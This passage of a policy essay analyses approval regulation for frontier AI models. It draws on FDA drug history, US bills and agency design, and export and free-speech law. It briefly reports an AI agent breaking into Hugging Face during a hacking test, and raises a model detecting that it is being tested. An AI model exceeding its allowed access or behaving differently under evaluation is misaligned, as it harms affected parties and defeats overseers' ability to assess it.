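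The classic evidence that approval can be too strict comes from the 1962 American drug law, which required proof of effectiveness as well as safety. Companies introduced an average of 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. According to the Cato Institute, developing a drug cost an estimated $24 million by 1976, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s.

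Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, compared the value of the missing drugs with the money patients saved by not buying ineffective ones. He used experts' ratings of drugs and estimates of consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would pay for a product and what they actually pay. He concluded that patients had lost far more than they saved, with a net effect like a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases.

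The sudden fall makes it hard to believe the law had no effect, but thalidomide had also made companies and doctors more cautious. Research using Britain as a comparison found that drug development became less productive there too, though by less than in the United States, which suggests that the law explains only part of the change. Reason's *Trends* (1973), a sympathetic account, predicted that the FDA would reject consumers' choices as a measure of a drug's worth. That would be a fair objection, because patients often can't tell whether a medicine worked.

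Peltzman's result is also weak evidence about safety review itself. The law had required proof of safety since 1938, so he measured the effect of adding a requirement to prove benefit. An agency that tested AI models only for catastrophic dangers would avoid some of the loss he found.

Estimates of deaths show that both kinds of mistake can be serious. Carpenter and Ting cite an estimate that the late arrival of alprenolol, a heart drug, caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year. They caution that the estimate was not based on a rigorous statistical method and that they know of nobody who has confirmed it. They also cite an FDA scientist's estimate that Vioxx, a painkiller the agency had approved, caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths between 1999 and 2003.

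Faster review isn't necessarily less safe. After the 1992 user-fee law paid for more reviewers, approval times fell. Carpenter and Ting looked for wrong approvals among 1,071 drugs, judging by decisions in other rich countries. Longer expected reviews were associated with more wrong approvals when these were defined as drugs that never reached the market in at least five of those countries, but there was no clear link when they were defined as drugs later withdrawn in at least one. One explanation in their model is that a costly application makes a company look more confident in its product, so the regulator approves it too readily. Both measures are rough, because a company may stay out of a foreign market for commercial reasons.

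COVID-19 vaccines reached the public within about a year partly because companies overlapped steps they usually do in sequence, while still running trials on tens of thousands of people. Checking an AI model's results during training would save time in the same way.

Nuclear power is a harder case to interpret. American regulators issued no permits to build new reactors between 1978 and 2012. Stricter rules after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island raised costs, but high interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand also discouraged construction. Where utilities burned coal instead, people breathed more polluted air, a harm that doesn't appear in a reactor's safety record. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the review for two new reactors took nearly four years, and construction took another 11 years for the first and 12 for the second. Rules can slow construction too, but a faster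 licence alone would have saved at most about a quarter of the total time.

Even without advance review, fear of lawsuits would keep companies somewhat cautious. Gans (2024) cites a study by Galasso and Luo that found patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

### When delay is a benefit

Critics of AI licensing think its delays would do more harm than the FDA's. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that holding back a general-purpose model could slow progress across the whole economy, because the same model might help doctors, drug researchers and security teams. It also points out that AI models often last only 10 to 15 months before being replaced. A four-month review would take between a quarter and two-fifths of that time.

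This is a good argument for fast reviews, but the loss from delay can be smaller than it implies. Customers would usually keep using the previous model while they waited, so they would lose only the added benefit of the new one. That loss could still be large if only the new model could find a cure or fix an urgent security flaw.

By 2022, some people were arguing the opposite, that the regulator should be slow. If a drug company were close to making a pill that would kill everyone, they argued, the FDA's slowness would be its greatest virtue. They thought AI was in a similar position, so even pointless paperwork could help by giving researchers more time to learn how to control it. In the formula above, *cT* would be negative, so delay would count as a benefit.

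The two sides disagree partly about the chance of extinction, but how much a delay would reduce that chance also matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that a year's delay costs $1 trillion and extinction would cost the equivalent of $1,000 trillion. The delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than 0.1 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 20% should therefore oppose the delay if the risk would still be 20% a year later, while someone who puts it at 1% should support the delay if a year of research would halve the risk.

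Whether a delay reduces the risk depends on what happens during it. Opponents in the 2022 debate warned that an agency might hold up safety research, and that rich developers could afford to comply while small safety groups could not. Supporters thought regulation was less likely to affect research that never reached customers, but that wouldn't be true of an agency that reviewed training. They also expected other governments to copy American rules. Even if China went ahead and caused the catastrophe a few years later, they thought the extra years would be well worth having. But the gain would be much smaller if foreign developers were only months behind.

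A deliberately obstructive agency is therefore a poor way to gain time. It would slow useful safety work along with dangerous training, and would have no reason to distinguish between them. If the government wants a pause, it should say what it is pausing and what researchers must learn before work can resume.

### Burdens of proof, deadlines and conditions

The burden of proof matters most when a test gives an unclear result. Suppose such a result leaves a 1% chance that a model is dangerous. With $500 billion at stake, the reviewer should approve the model, because 1% is below the 3.8% threshold. With $5 trillion at stake, the threshold falls to 0.4%, so the reviewer should refuse. An agency could therefore require the company to prove safety for the worst dangers, as Hinton wants, and require the government to prove danger for lesser ones.

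*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* objects that under a "proven safe" standard, a company wouldn't know what safety means or how long the proof will take. The agency could partly answer this by publishing the harms it considers, the evidence it accepts and the level of doubt it tolerates. It should not present a guess as a precise probability, especially when the model may have detected that it was being tested.

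Deadlines limit delay, but approving a product automatically when the deadline passes is risky. Under a 1938 US law, a company could start selling a drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer of thalidomide, kept it off the market from 1960 by repeatedly asking for more information, which restarted the 60-day period. By the time the company gave up, European doctors had linked the drug to birth defects. Congress ended automatic approval in 1962.

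If the most dangerous products are also the hardest to assess, their reviews are the most likely to miss the deadline. Suppose half the dangerous models that the agency would have stopped are approved automatically because time runs out. The review then catches 30% of dangerous models instead of 60%, and the break-even share doubles to 2.0%. Automatic permission makes more sense for low-risk changes, where a mistake does little harm. For serious dangers, the law could penalise the agency for lateness without approving the product. A May 2025 executive order on nuclear licensing took this approach. It required the regulator to set deadlines of at most 18 months for new reactors and to enforce them by capping the fees it charges applicants.

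Conditional approval lets people use a product while the agency gathers more evidence. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani, 2022) compares advance approval, later withdrawal and liability, and concludes that advance approval, where used, should be lenient. That advice suits products that an agency can withdraw in time. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) examines when a regulator should promise not to reopen a decision, given that some evidence appears only after an activity starts, when stopping and undoing the activity is costly. Such a promise would give companies confidence to invest, but it would be unwise for an AI model whose dangers might emerge later.

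A permission that expires requires the company to show why use should continue. It also gives the company a reason to finish the tests it promised. The agency would need to review the renewal before the expiry date, or its own delay would interrupt a useful service.

How much doubt the agency can accept depends on whether it can reverse the approval. Suppose it could withdraw a hosted model after the model had done a fifth of the possible $500 billion of harm. The possible harm would then be $100 billion, and the threshold for refusal would rise from 3.8% to about 17%. If the company publishes the weights, the agency can't withdraw the model, so the threshold stays at 3.8%. The agency could therefore be right to give a model with a 10% chance of being dangerous conditional approval to run on the company's own computers, but to refuse to let the company publish the weights.

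## Who decides, and how the agency is kept independent

Someone has to make decisions such as letting a developer run a model with a 10% chance of being dangerous on its own computers, but not offer it as a free download. Several US offices already make similar decisions. The Bureau of Industry and Security licenses chip exports, the CDC and the Department of Agriculture license laboratories that hold select agents, and the EPA reviews new chemicals. CAISI tests AI models but can't block them. Congress could merge these jobs into one agency, or leave them where they are and create a regulator for AI alone.

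### One agency or several

A single agency could share scarce staff and equipment across fields. Reviewers in every field need security clearances, secure rooms, contacts in the intelligence services, and lawyers who can defend a refusal in court.

It could also handle cases that cross fields. Suppose Heron's developer wants to connect the model to a laboratory that builds DNA automatically. The review would need an AI reviewer to measure how well Heron plans experiments and a pathogen specialist to judge which organisms matter, because each may lack the other's knowledge. Separate agencies that each examined only their own half might both approve a combination that neither would have accepted as a whole. An earlier U.S. Senate bill proposed combining some of these fields under one Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, which would oversee frontier models, chips and cloud computing.

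Thierer and Chilson, who called licensing a recipe for stagnation, argue that companies will use AI in almost everything, so a regulator of all AI would be a regulator of the whole economy. This argument is convincing against an agency that reviews hiring software and shopping recommendations, but less so against one that reviews only the few products capable of mass harm, provided the law defines those products narrowly.

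Mergers are also slow. Congress combined 22 agencies and offices into the Department of Homeland Security, which opened in 2003. GAO put the merger on its list of high-risk programmes that year, and some of the department's management problems remained two decades later. Inspectors who know how to check a pathogen laboratory would spend part of a similar transition learning new procedures and computer systems.

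Congress would struggle to pass the law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the Great American AI Act was split into 11 bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because they wanted to protect their own jurisdictions. A bill that also moved oversight of pathogens and chemicals to a new agency would involve even more committees.

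A cheaper arrangement would keep the specialist agencies and add a small joint office for difficult cases. The committee that reviews foreign purchases of American companies works roughly this way. The Treasury receives each case and brings in the departments that know the subject. The committee normally has 45 days for a first review and 45 more for an investigation. Heron's developer would file once, and the joint office would send the application to AI and pathogen reviewers together.

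The law would have to name a lead agency for each case, or each agency might wait for the other to act. It should also say how to settle disagreements, for example by letting a written objection from either agency stop an approval until a named official decides. The arrangement would fail if an agency didn't recognise a danger outside its own field and so never referred the case. Random checks of cases that agencies didn't refer would catch some of these mistakes.

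### The bills before Congress

None of the American proposals had become law by early December 2026. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January. However, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law. Bills that Congress hasn't passed by January will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. President Trump, who favours self-policing, could veto whatever passes.

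Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he announced on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service, comes closest to approval regulation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime, in which developers need approval before they release an advanced model. The bill relies on independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government approves to audit AI developers.

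The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how quickly a developer's models gain capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

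That limit resembles the adaptive speed limit Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend, but it would apply to development, which a cap on the number of customers does not affect. The draft's main weakness is that, although the secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. By then, developers would probably have replaced their current models.

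The FRONTIER Act leaves more to the companies. Under the version introduced in July, a new under secretary of commerce would license the verification organisations. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later substantial modifications as well as the original run.

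*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a commentary by amuse on X, says that only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need continuing assessment. The assessor would judge whether the company's own safety framework, if properly followed, is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*, likes this approach because technical standards written into a statute would go out of date. But a developer could have a good framework and still release a model whose dangers its tests had missed.

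The July text of the bill would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan has since revised the bill. The new version would override only weaker state laws, according to a summary she published on 19 November (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had not joined the new version by 4 December.

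Under Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and Baker Botts notes that no other federal agency could suspend it. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. That is probably right, since the June order against Fable 5 took effect without a court. But a judge would have made the government explain its evidence before the model went offline.

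Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an AI regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. Brokers pay for FINRA and must follow its rules, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it. The AI regulator would also report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a similar plan in July, with a board of independent technical experts and tests developed with national laboratories. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised Hassabis's plan.

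An industry-funded body could pay high salaries and buy computing power without waiting for Congress. But FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it does not depend on any one of them. An AI version would depend on about five companies, all of which could benefit from standards that newcomers find hard to meet. The SEC also has no particular expertise in viruses or network attacks. As of July, the administration had not decided how to fund the body or what the SEC would do. In September, it signed a voluntary accord with the companies.

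| Design | Who tests | Who can stop a model | Grounds | Timing and appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The model lacks approval | Approval must come before release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary | Unacceptable danger | Emergency powers almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |
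| FRONTIER Act, July version | Licensed organisations assess the company's safety framework | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Administrative review of emergency orders, with limited court review |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered outside evaluators | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Near-term danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Evaluators report within 72 hours, and the court decides before any halt |
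| Hassabis's standards body | Independent technical experts paid for by industry | Not settled | Tests developed with government | Not settled |

Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security the power to order an AI system slowed or shut down after an incident, and to fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Lieu introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face during a hacking test. The bill excludes incidents in structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. According to Broadband Breakfast, it might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

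Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would go further than any of the designs in the table. It would require AI companies worth at least $1 billion to get a charter from Congress, and smaller ones to get a charter from a new authority. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that companies would have to seek reapproval every 10 years. A vote in Congress on each large company would invite political bargaining.

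Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to permanently ban superintelligence, which their summary defines partly as systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that Sanders has proposed 20-year prison terms for anyone who develops it. Even a ban would need a reviewer to test models near the limit and decide whether the ban applies to them.

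### Staff, pay and fees

A duty to test models achieves little if the government has too few people to do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework that requires CAISI to evaluate models before release but lets the developer go ahead if CAISI misses a deadline. The strength of that requirement depends on CAISI's staff and tools. The July version of the FRONTIER Act has a related problem, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The bill creates the under secretary's office in one line of its definitions, then gives that office 180 days to set up the new rules.

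Most researchers who could evaluate a frontier model work for the companies that build them, and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector (Hatheway 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). Ordinary federal salaries stop at a little under $200,000, far below what a leading AI company pays a senior researcher. Congress has given the SEC and the bank regulators their own, higher pay scales, and since 2016 it has let the FDA pay some scientists up to $400,000. An AI agency would need at least as much freedom over pay. It could also attract researchers with the chance to compare unreleased models from every developer, which no company can offer.

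The agency would also need a steady income. CAISI has no funding unless Congress approves it, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. Suppose an agency employed 500 people at $300,000 a year each, including overheads, and spent $100 million a year on computing. Its annual budget would be $250 million. If five companies each spent $3.3 billion a year on AI development, about the level at which the FRONTIER Act requires continuing assessment, a levy of about 1.5% on that spending would cover the budget. The agency's costs are invented, but the largest developers could afford them even if they were several times higher.

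An annual levy would avoid the patent office's incentive to approve more, but it could still give companies influence. User fees pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs, and every five years the FDA negotiates its review targets with the industry, which bargains for speed. Congress should therefore set the levy itself and let the new agency hold a reserve, so that neither a company's complaints nor a late budget could stop its work.

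Reviewers would handle both companies' trade secrets and classified government information. A developer won't willingly reveal its training methods if a reviewer might take them to a competitor, although federal law already makes it a crime for officials to leak trade secrets. Some government tests are classified, so evaluators need security clearances, which can take months and rule out many foreign researchers. If the agency refuses a company, the company also has to know enough about any secret evidence to answer it. The agency could give the company an unclassified summary and show the rest to a lawyer and a technical expert who both have clearances.

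### Delegated checks and the Boeing 737 MAX

The agency could manage with fewer officials by letting private organisations do the checking. In American aviation, the model for Amodei's proposal, manufacturers even check much of their own work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to approve designs. They are supposed to act for the FAA, but the manufacturer pays them.

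Boeing gave the 737 MAX software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down automatically. It relied on one sensor at a time. False readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about the aircraft's MCAS flight-control software to assess it independently. In September 2020, a House committee reported that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly. The pilot called the result "catastrophic". Four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but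 the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who replied perceived potential undue pressure.

The FAA made serious mistakes of its own. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that MCAS could cause about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it, yet the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. American airlines went from 2009 to 2025 without a major fatal crash, however, so delegation has a better record than this one aircraft suggests. Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee a manufacturer selects for this work, and managers who interfere with these employees face penalties.

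The independent verification organisations in the AI bills would not be part of the developer, which is an improvement. But AI evaluators currently contract with the companies they evaluate. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, sees this as a possible conflict of interest. She was behind two state laws signed in September, one that sets standards for verification organisations and one that creates a registry of evaluators.

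Anthropic's draft would let a developer pay its evaluator if the payment doesn't affect the evaluator's independence. An agency could hardly check whether that condition is met, because an evaluator who hopes for another contract may become lenient without being asked to.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests a better arrangement. Factories there had to pay for pollution audits and chose their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, worked with the state regulator to change this for a random half of the factories in their study. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution. An AI safety assessment would be harder to recheck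 than a chimney reading, but the agency could still choose the auditor and control the payment.

The plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) includes part of this. The government would do most of the checking at first and accredit private verifiers. In the final phase, it would assign one verifier to each kind of risk. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, also from ARI, explains that the government must start because an independent private market for this work doesn't exist yet. The July FRONTIER bill would have GAO review that market every year for capacity, barriers to entry and independence. These reviews matter because an agency with only three approved verifiers would find it hard to suspend a bad one.

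### Capture and political misuse

An agency can fail by serving the companies it oversees, or by letting politicians use it against companies they dislike. Protecting against one failure can make the other more likely. Fixed terms and guaranteed funding make it harder for a president to pressure reviewers, but the reviewers may then hear mostly from the companies. Close supervision by elected officials reduces the risk that the agency will serve the companies, but increases the risk of political misuse.

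Critics who worry about capture point to companies' influence on the current proposals. AI Central's commentary *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* argues that the response to the Hugging Face breach came largely from the companies whose engineering practices caused it. amuse on X adds that OpenAI's lobbyists support parts of the FRONTIER Act, and that a shortage of approved assessors could keep competitors out as effectively as a ban.

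A company may support regulation because it fears the technology, wants fewer competitors, or both, so the details of a bill are better evidence of capture than the company's support for it. The FRONTIER Act reserves its most expensive duty for companies with revenue above $5 billion, so it would protect incumbents less than a rule that applied to every company. Hashim complains that Anthropic's draft requires too little of Anthropic itself, which would be another form of capture.

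The danger of political misuse is greatest when one official can make the decision alone. MONITOR, SAFE and FRONTIER would all put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, influenced his decisions about Megaspeed. They have not established that the holdings did, but a secretary with power over every frontier model would face more questions of this kind. Congress dealt with a similar conflict in 1974, when it took nuclear safety away from the commission that also promoted reactors and gave it to a separate regulator.

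Rasser replies to both groups of critics that having no institution is also a kind of capture. In June, one company's unverified report helped take another company's product off the market, and the government had no trusted procedure to check the report. This example shows that companies can exert influence without an agency, but not that an agency would be harder to influence. Permanent control over every release would be worth far more to lobbyists and presidents than an occasional emergency order, so an agency would need stronger safeguards.

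Rasser accepts that CAISI is now too exposed to politics, because its job has changed with each administration and the Commerce Secretary can replace its leaders. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have kept a director appointed by the secretary, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Rasser wants fixed terms, protected funding and compulsory written findings. He would also put the burden of proof on the government. For the worst dangers, where an unclear result may justify a refusal, the law could instead require the agency to explain why the result wasn't good enough.

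### Safeguards for an independent agency

Publishing the reasons for its decisions would help the agency guard against both failures. If two developers had similar test results and only one got permission, outsiders could ask why. The agency should also publish a list of its meetings with companies and politicians.

A group of commissioners is harder to control than a single director. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five commissioners, who serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three can belong to the same party. A commission would be slow in an emergency, so the chair could have the power to stop a model for 72 hours while the other commissioners considered the evidence. Fixed terms would protect the commissioners only if the president couldn't dismiss them early, and whether the president can do so is a constitutional question.

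Appeals usually come from companies that were denied approval, so they push an agency towards approving more. People who will later be harmed by a wrong approval don't know they have anything to appeal. The agency could partly correct this imbalance by letting its reviewers publish dissents and letting another agency require a second review. The House committee that investigated Boeing found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected. If those engineers had published dissents, Congress and the public would at least have known about the disagreements.

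The agency would also have to limit which jobs its reviewers can take after they leave. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them. American law bars senior officials from lobbying their former agency for a year after they leave, but it usually lets them work for a company the agency oversees.

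A two-year ban, after leaving the agency, on working for any developer it reviews would be stricter, but it would discourage the AI specialists the agency most needs from joining, since few other employers could use their skills. Paying them for part of that time would make the ban easier to accept. New recruits should sell their shares in AI companies and take no part in reviewing their former employer's applications for two years. About five companies are at the frontier, so a recruit from one could still review models from the other four.

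## What the law allows

No American agency can currently require approval for AI models in general, so Congress would have to pass a law. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, examined whether the government could track and license AI hardware, training and releases under the laws it already had. Their short answer was no, but they found several powers that could do part of the job:

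| Existing power | What officials could do with it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, information powers | Make companies report training runs and test results | Gives no power to refuse a model |
| Defense Production Act, priority powers | Decide who gets scarce goods, such as chips, first | Congress meant it to secure supplies, not to restrict products |
| Export controls | License chips, software and technology sent abroad | Don't cover sales to Americans at home |
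| Emergency sanctions | Block dealings with foreign people and companies | Can't restrict "informational materials" |
| Communications Act of 1934 | Shut down electronic devices, possibly including servers, in a national emergency | Too drastic for routine review |
| Federal contracts and grants | Require safety tests as a condition of payment | Bind only those who take the money |

President Biden's 2023 order used the first of these powers to make developers report test results. Nobody had challenged this requirement in court by the time President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) still advises against building an approval system on the Defense Production Act, because a court could easily decide that a law about supplies doesn't let officials block a release.

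The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 also covered exports of some model weights. It exempted open-weight models and closed models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm King & Spalding. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the Trump administration abolished the unenforced rule, including its control on weights, in November 2026.

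### When using a model counts as an export

The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was based on the assumption that a company exports a model when a foreigner uses it, even if the model stays on American servers. Suppose a model called Heron runs in Virginia. Sending its weights to an office in Toronto would be an export. Letting a French engineer in California copy them could be a "deemed export", because American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to her home country. But a customer in Toronto who asks Heron to correct a spreadsheet receives the corrected spreadsheet, not the weights.

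Loveless argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export rules have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to control. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests another argument for the government. The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so a model's answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool might itself count as technology. The government could also argue that foreign users can train a copy of a model on its answers.

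Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds these arguments strained. The letter restricted the models themselves and didn't name any controlled item that their answers would help build. BIS, the export-control office, said in 2016 that potential access alone doesn't count as releasing technology. Its deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, although experts can sometimes reconstruct the original source code from it. Copying a model through its answers is similarly laborious.

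BIS had also said in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software isn't an export, and Mayer Brown notes that those opinions were still on its website. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to give BIS power over remote access, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The vote suggests that members didn't think BIS already had that power.

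The critics have the better argument about ordinary use. Rozenshtein's theory could justify blocking dangerous answers, but a ban on all foreign users would need evidence that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate those answers from harmless ones. The November 2026 rule on rented chips mostly avoids this problem because it controls exports of the chips themselves.

Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the June order, filed its case on 23 June, The Next Web (2026) reports. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide. But the department "reserves the right to reevaluate", according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), so it could issue another order.

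Even if the government's reading is right, export law is a poor basis for approval regulation. It doesn't cover an American who uses Heron at home. Its rules also exempt software that is already widely available, so the law is weakest against open-weight models, which are the hardest to recall.

### Computer code and the hydrogen bomb

An agency that controls what people publish must also comply with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means banning something before it is published. They usually prefer to let people publish and punish them afterwards if they broke the law.

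In the 1990s the government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 1999, holding that the First Amendment protected his source code, which programmers write and read. The court objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline for decisions, and that applicants couldn't challenge a refusal in court. It later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so *Bernstein* set no binding precedent.

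Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech, but said judges must also consider what the code does when a computer runs it. Courts have since upheld several restrictions that target a program's function, and have refused to block limits on files for 3D-printing guns.

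Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not its weights, which are machine instructions that nobody reads as prose. This is plausible, but the Supreme Court has never decided the question. Researchers publish weights so others can study and adapt them, and a court might see that as scientific communication. Mark and Scher also expect courts to protect a model's answers as the user's speech.

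The government has occasionally stopped a publication because its contents were dangerous. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about the design of atomic weapons from the moment someone creates it, even if a private citizen works it out without government secrets. Lawyers call such information "born secret". A federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily banned the article, reasoning that a nuclear war could end both life and free speech. Six months later a newspaper published similar information, and the government dropped the case before a higher court could rule.

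*United States v. The Progressive* is therefore weak support for a new secrecy law. Judges often use a demanding test from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, in which Justice Potter Stewart asked whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The government could point to Hiroshima when it argued about bomb designs, but it would have a much harder time showing that a paper on a better AI training method would surely cause a catastrophe.

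An agency's powers would therefore depend on what someone wanted to do:

| Activity | Likely free-speech protection | What an agency could probably require |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the engineer's DNA machine | Little, because this is ordinary commerce | Approval, with the seller proving safety |
| Publishing Heron's weights | Unsettled, but possibly substantial | Approval under clear standards, with a quick decision and access to a court |
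| Publishing a research paper | Very strong | Permission only in extreme cases |
| Altering the plague bacterium in a laboratory | Little for the experiment, but strong for a paper about it | A licence for the experiment |

In 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to omit some details of bird flu experiments. It had no power to compel them, and it later changed its mind. The Dutch government made Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, get an export licence before he published one of the studies. He obtained the licence under protest. European courts generally ask whether a restriction on speech is proportionate to its purpose, so reviewing a dangerous paper is easier to defend in Europe than in the United States. An American agency would do better to control the experiment before there is anything to publish.

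### Whether approval of models would survive

Mark and Scher conclude that approval regulation would be legally sound. Scher's institute wants to halt the development of far more capable AI, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but their reasoning deserves attention. They treat a licence to release a model as an administrative prior restraint, which courts can accept if the agency has clear standards and decides promptly, the company can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal.

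The last safeguard conflicts with Hinton's rule that a company should have to prove its model safe. If a court treated Heron's weights as speech, the agency couldn't refuse publication merely because the test results were unclear. It would have to show why that much uncertainty was too dangerous for a model that nobody could recall. The conflict is less serious for hosted models, because selling access is more like ordinary commerce. Customers could still argue, though, that they have a right to use Heron to express themselves.

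The safeguards may be unnecessary if a rule applies regardless of what the speech is about. A test that counts how often Heron breaks into a practice network mainly measures what the model does, but a test of whether Heron can explain how to make a virus depends on the meaning of its words. A court could apply strict scrutiny to the second test, which would require the government to have a compelling reason and to restrict no more speech than necessary.

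Mark and Scher think the government could meet this standard. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government ban people from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist groups. The government didn't have to prove that the groups were about to attack. However, that ban covered help coordinated with particular foreign groups, which the Court distinguished from independent speech. Publishing weights for anyone to download is closer to independent speech, so the case supports them less than they suggest.

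Their conclusion is probably right for hosted models and narrow tests of mass harm, but too confident for open weights. The agency would have a better chance in court if it barred the company from publishing Heron's weights but let it offer Heron on its own computers. Courts consider whether a restriction leaves people other ways to communicate, and hosted access would be an important one.

### How much Congress can leave to the agency

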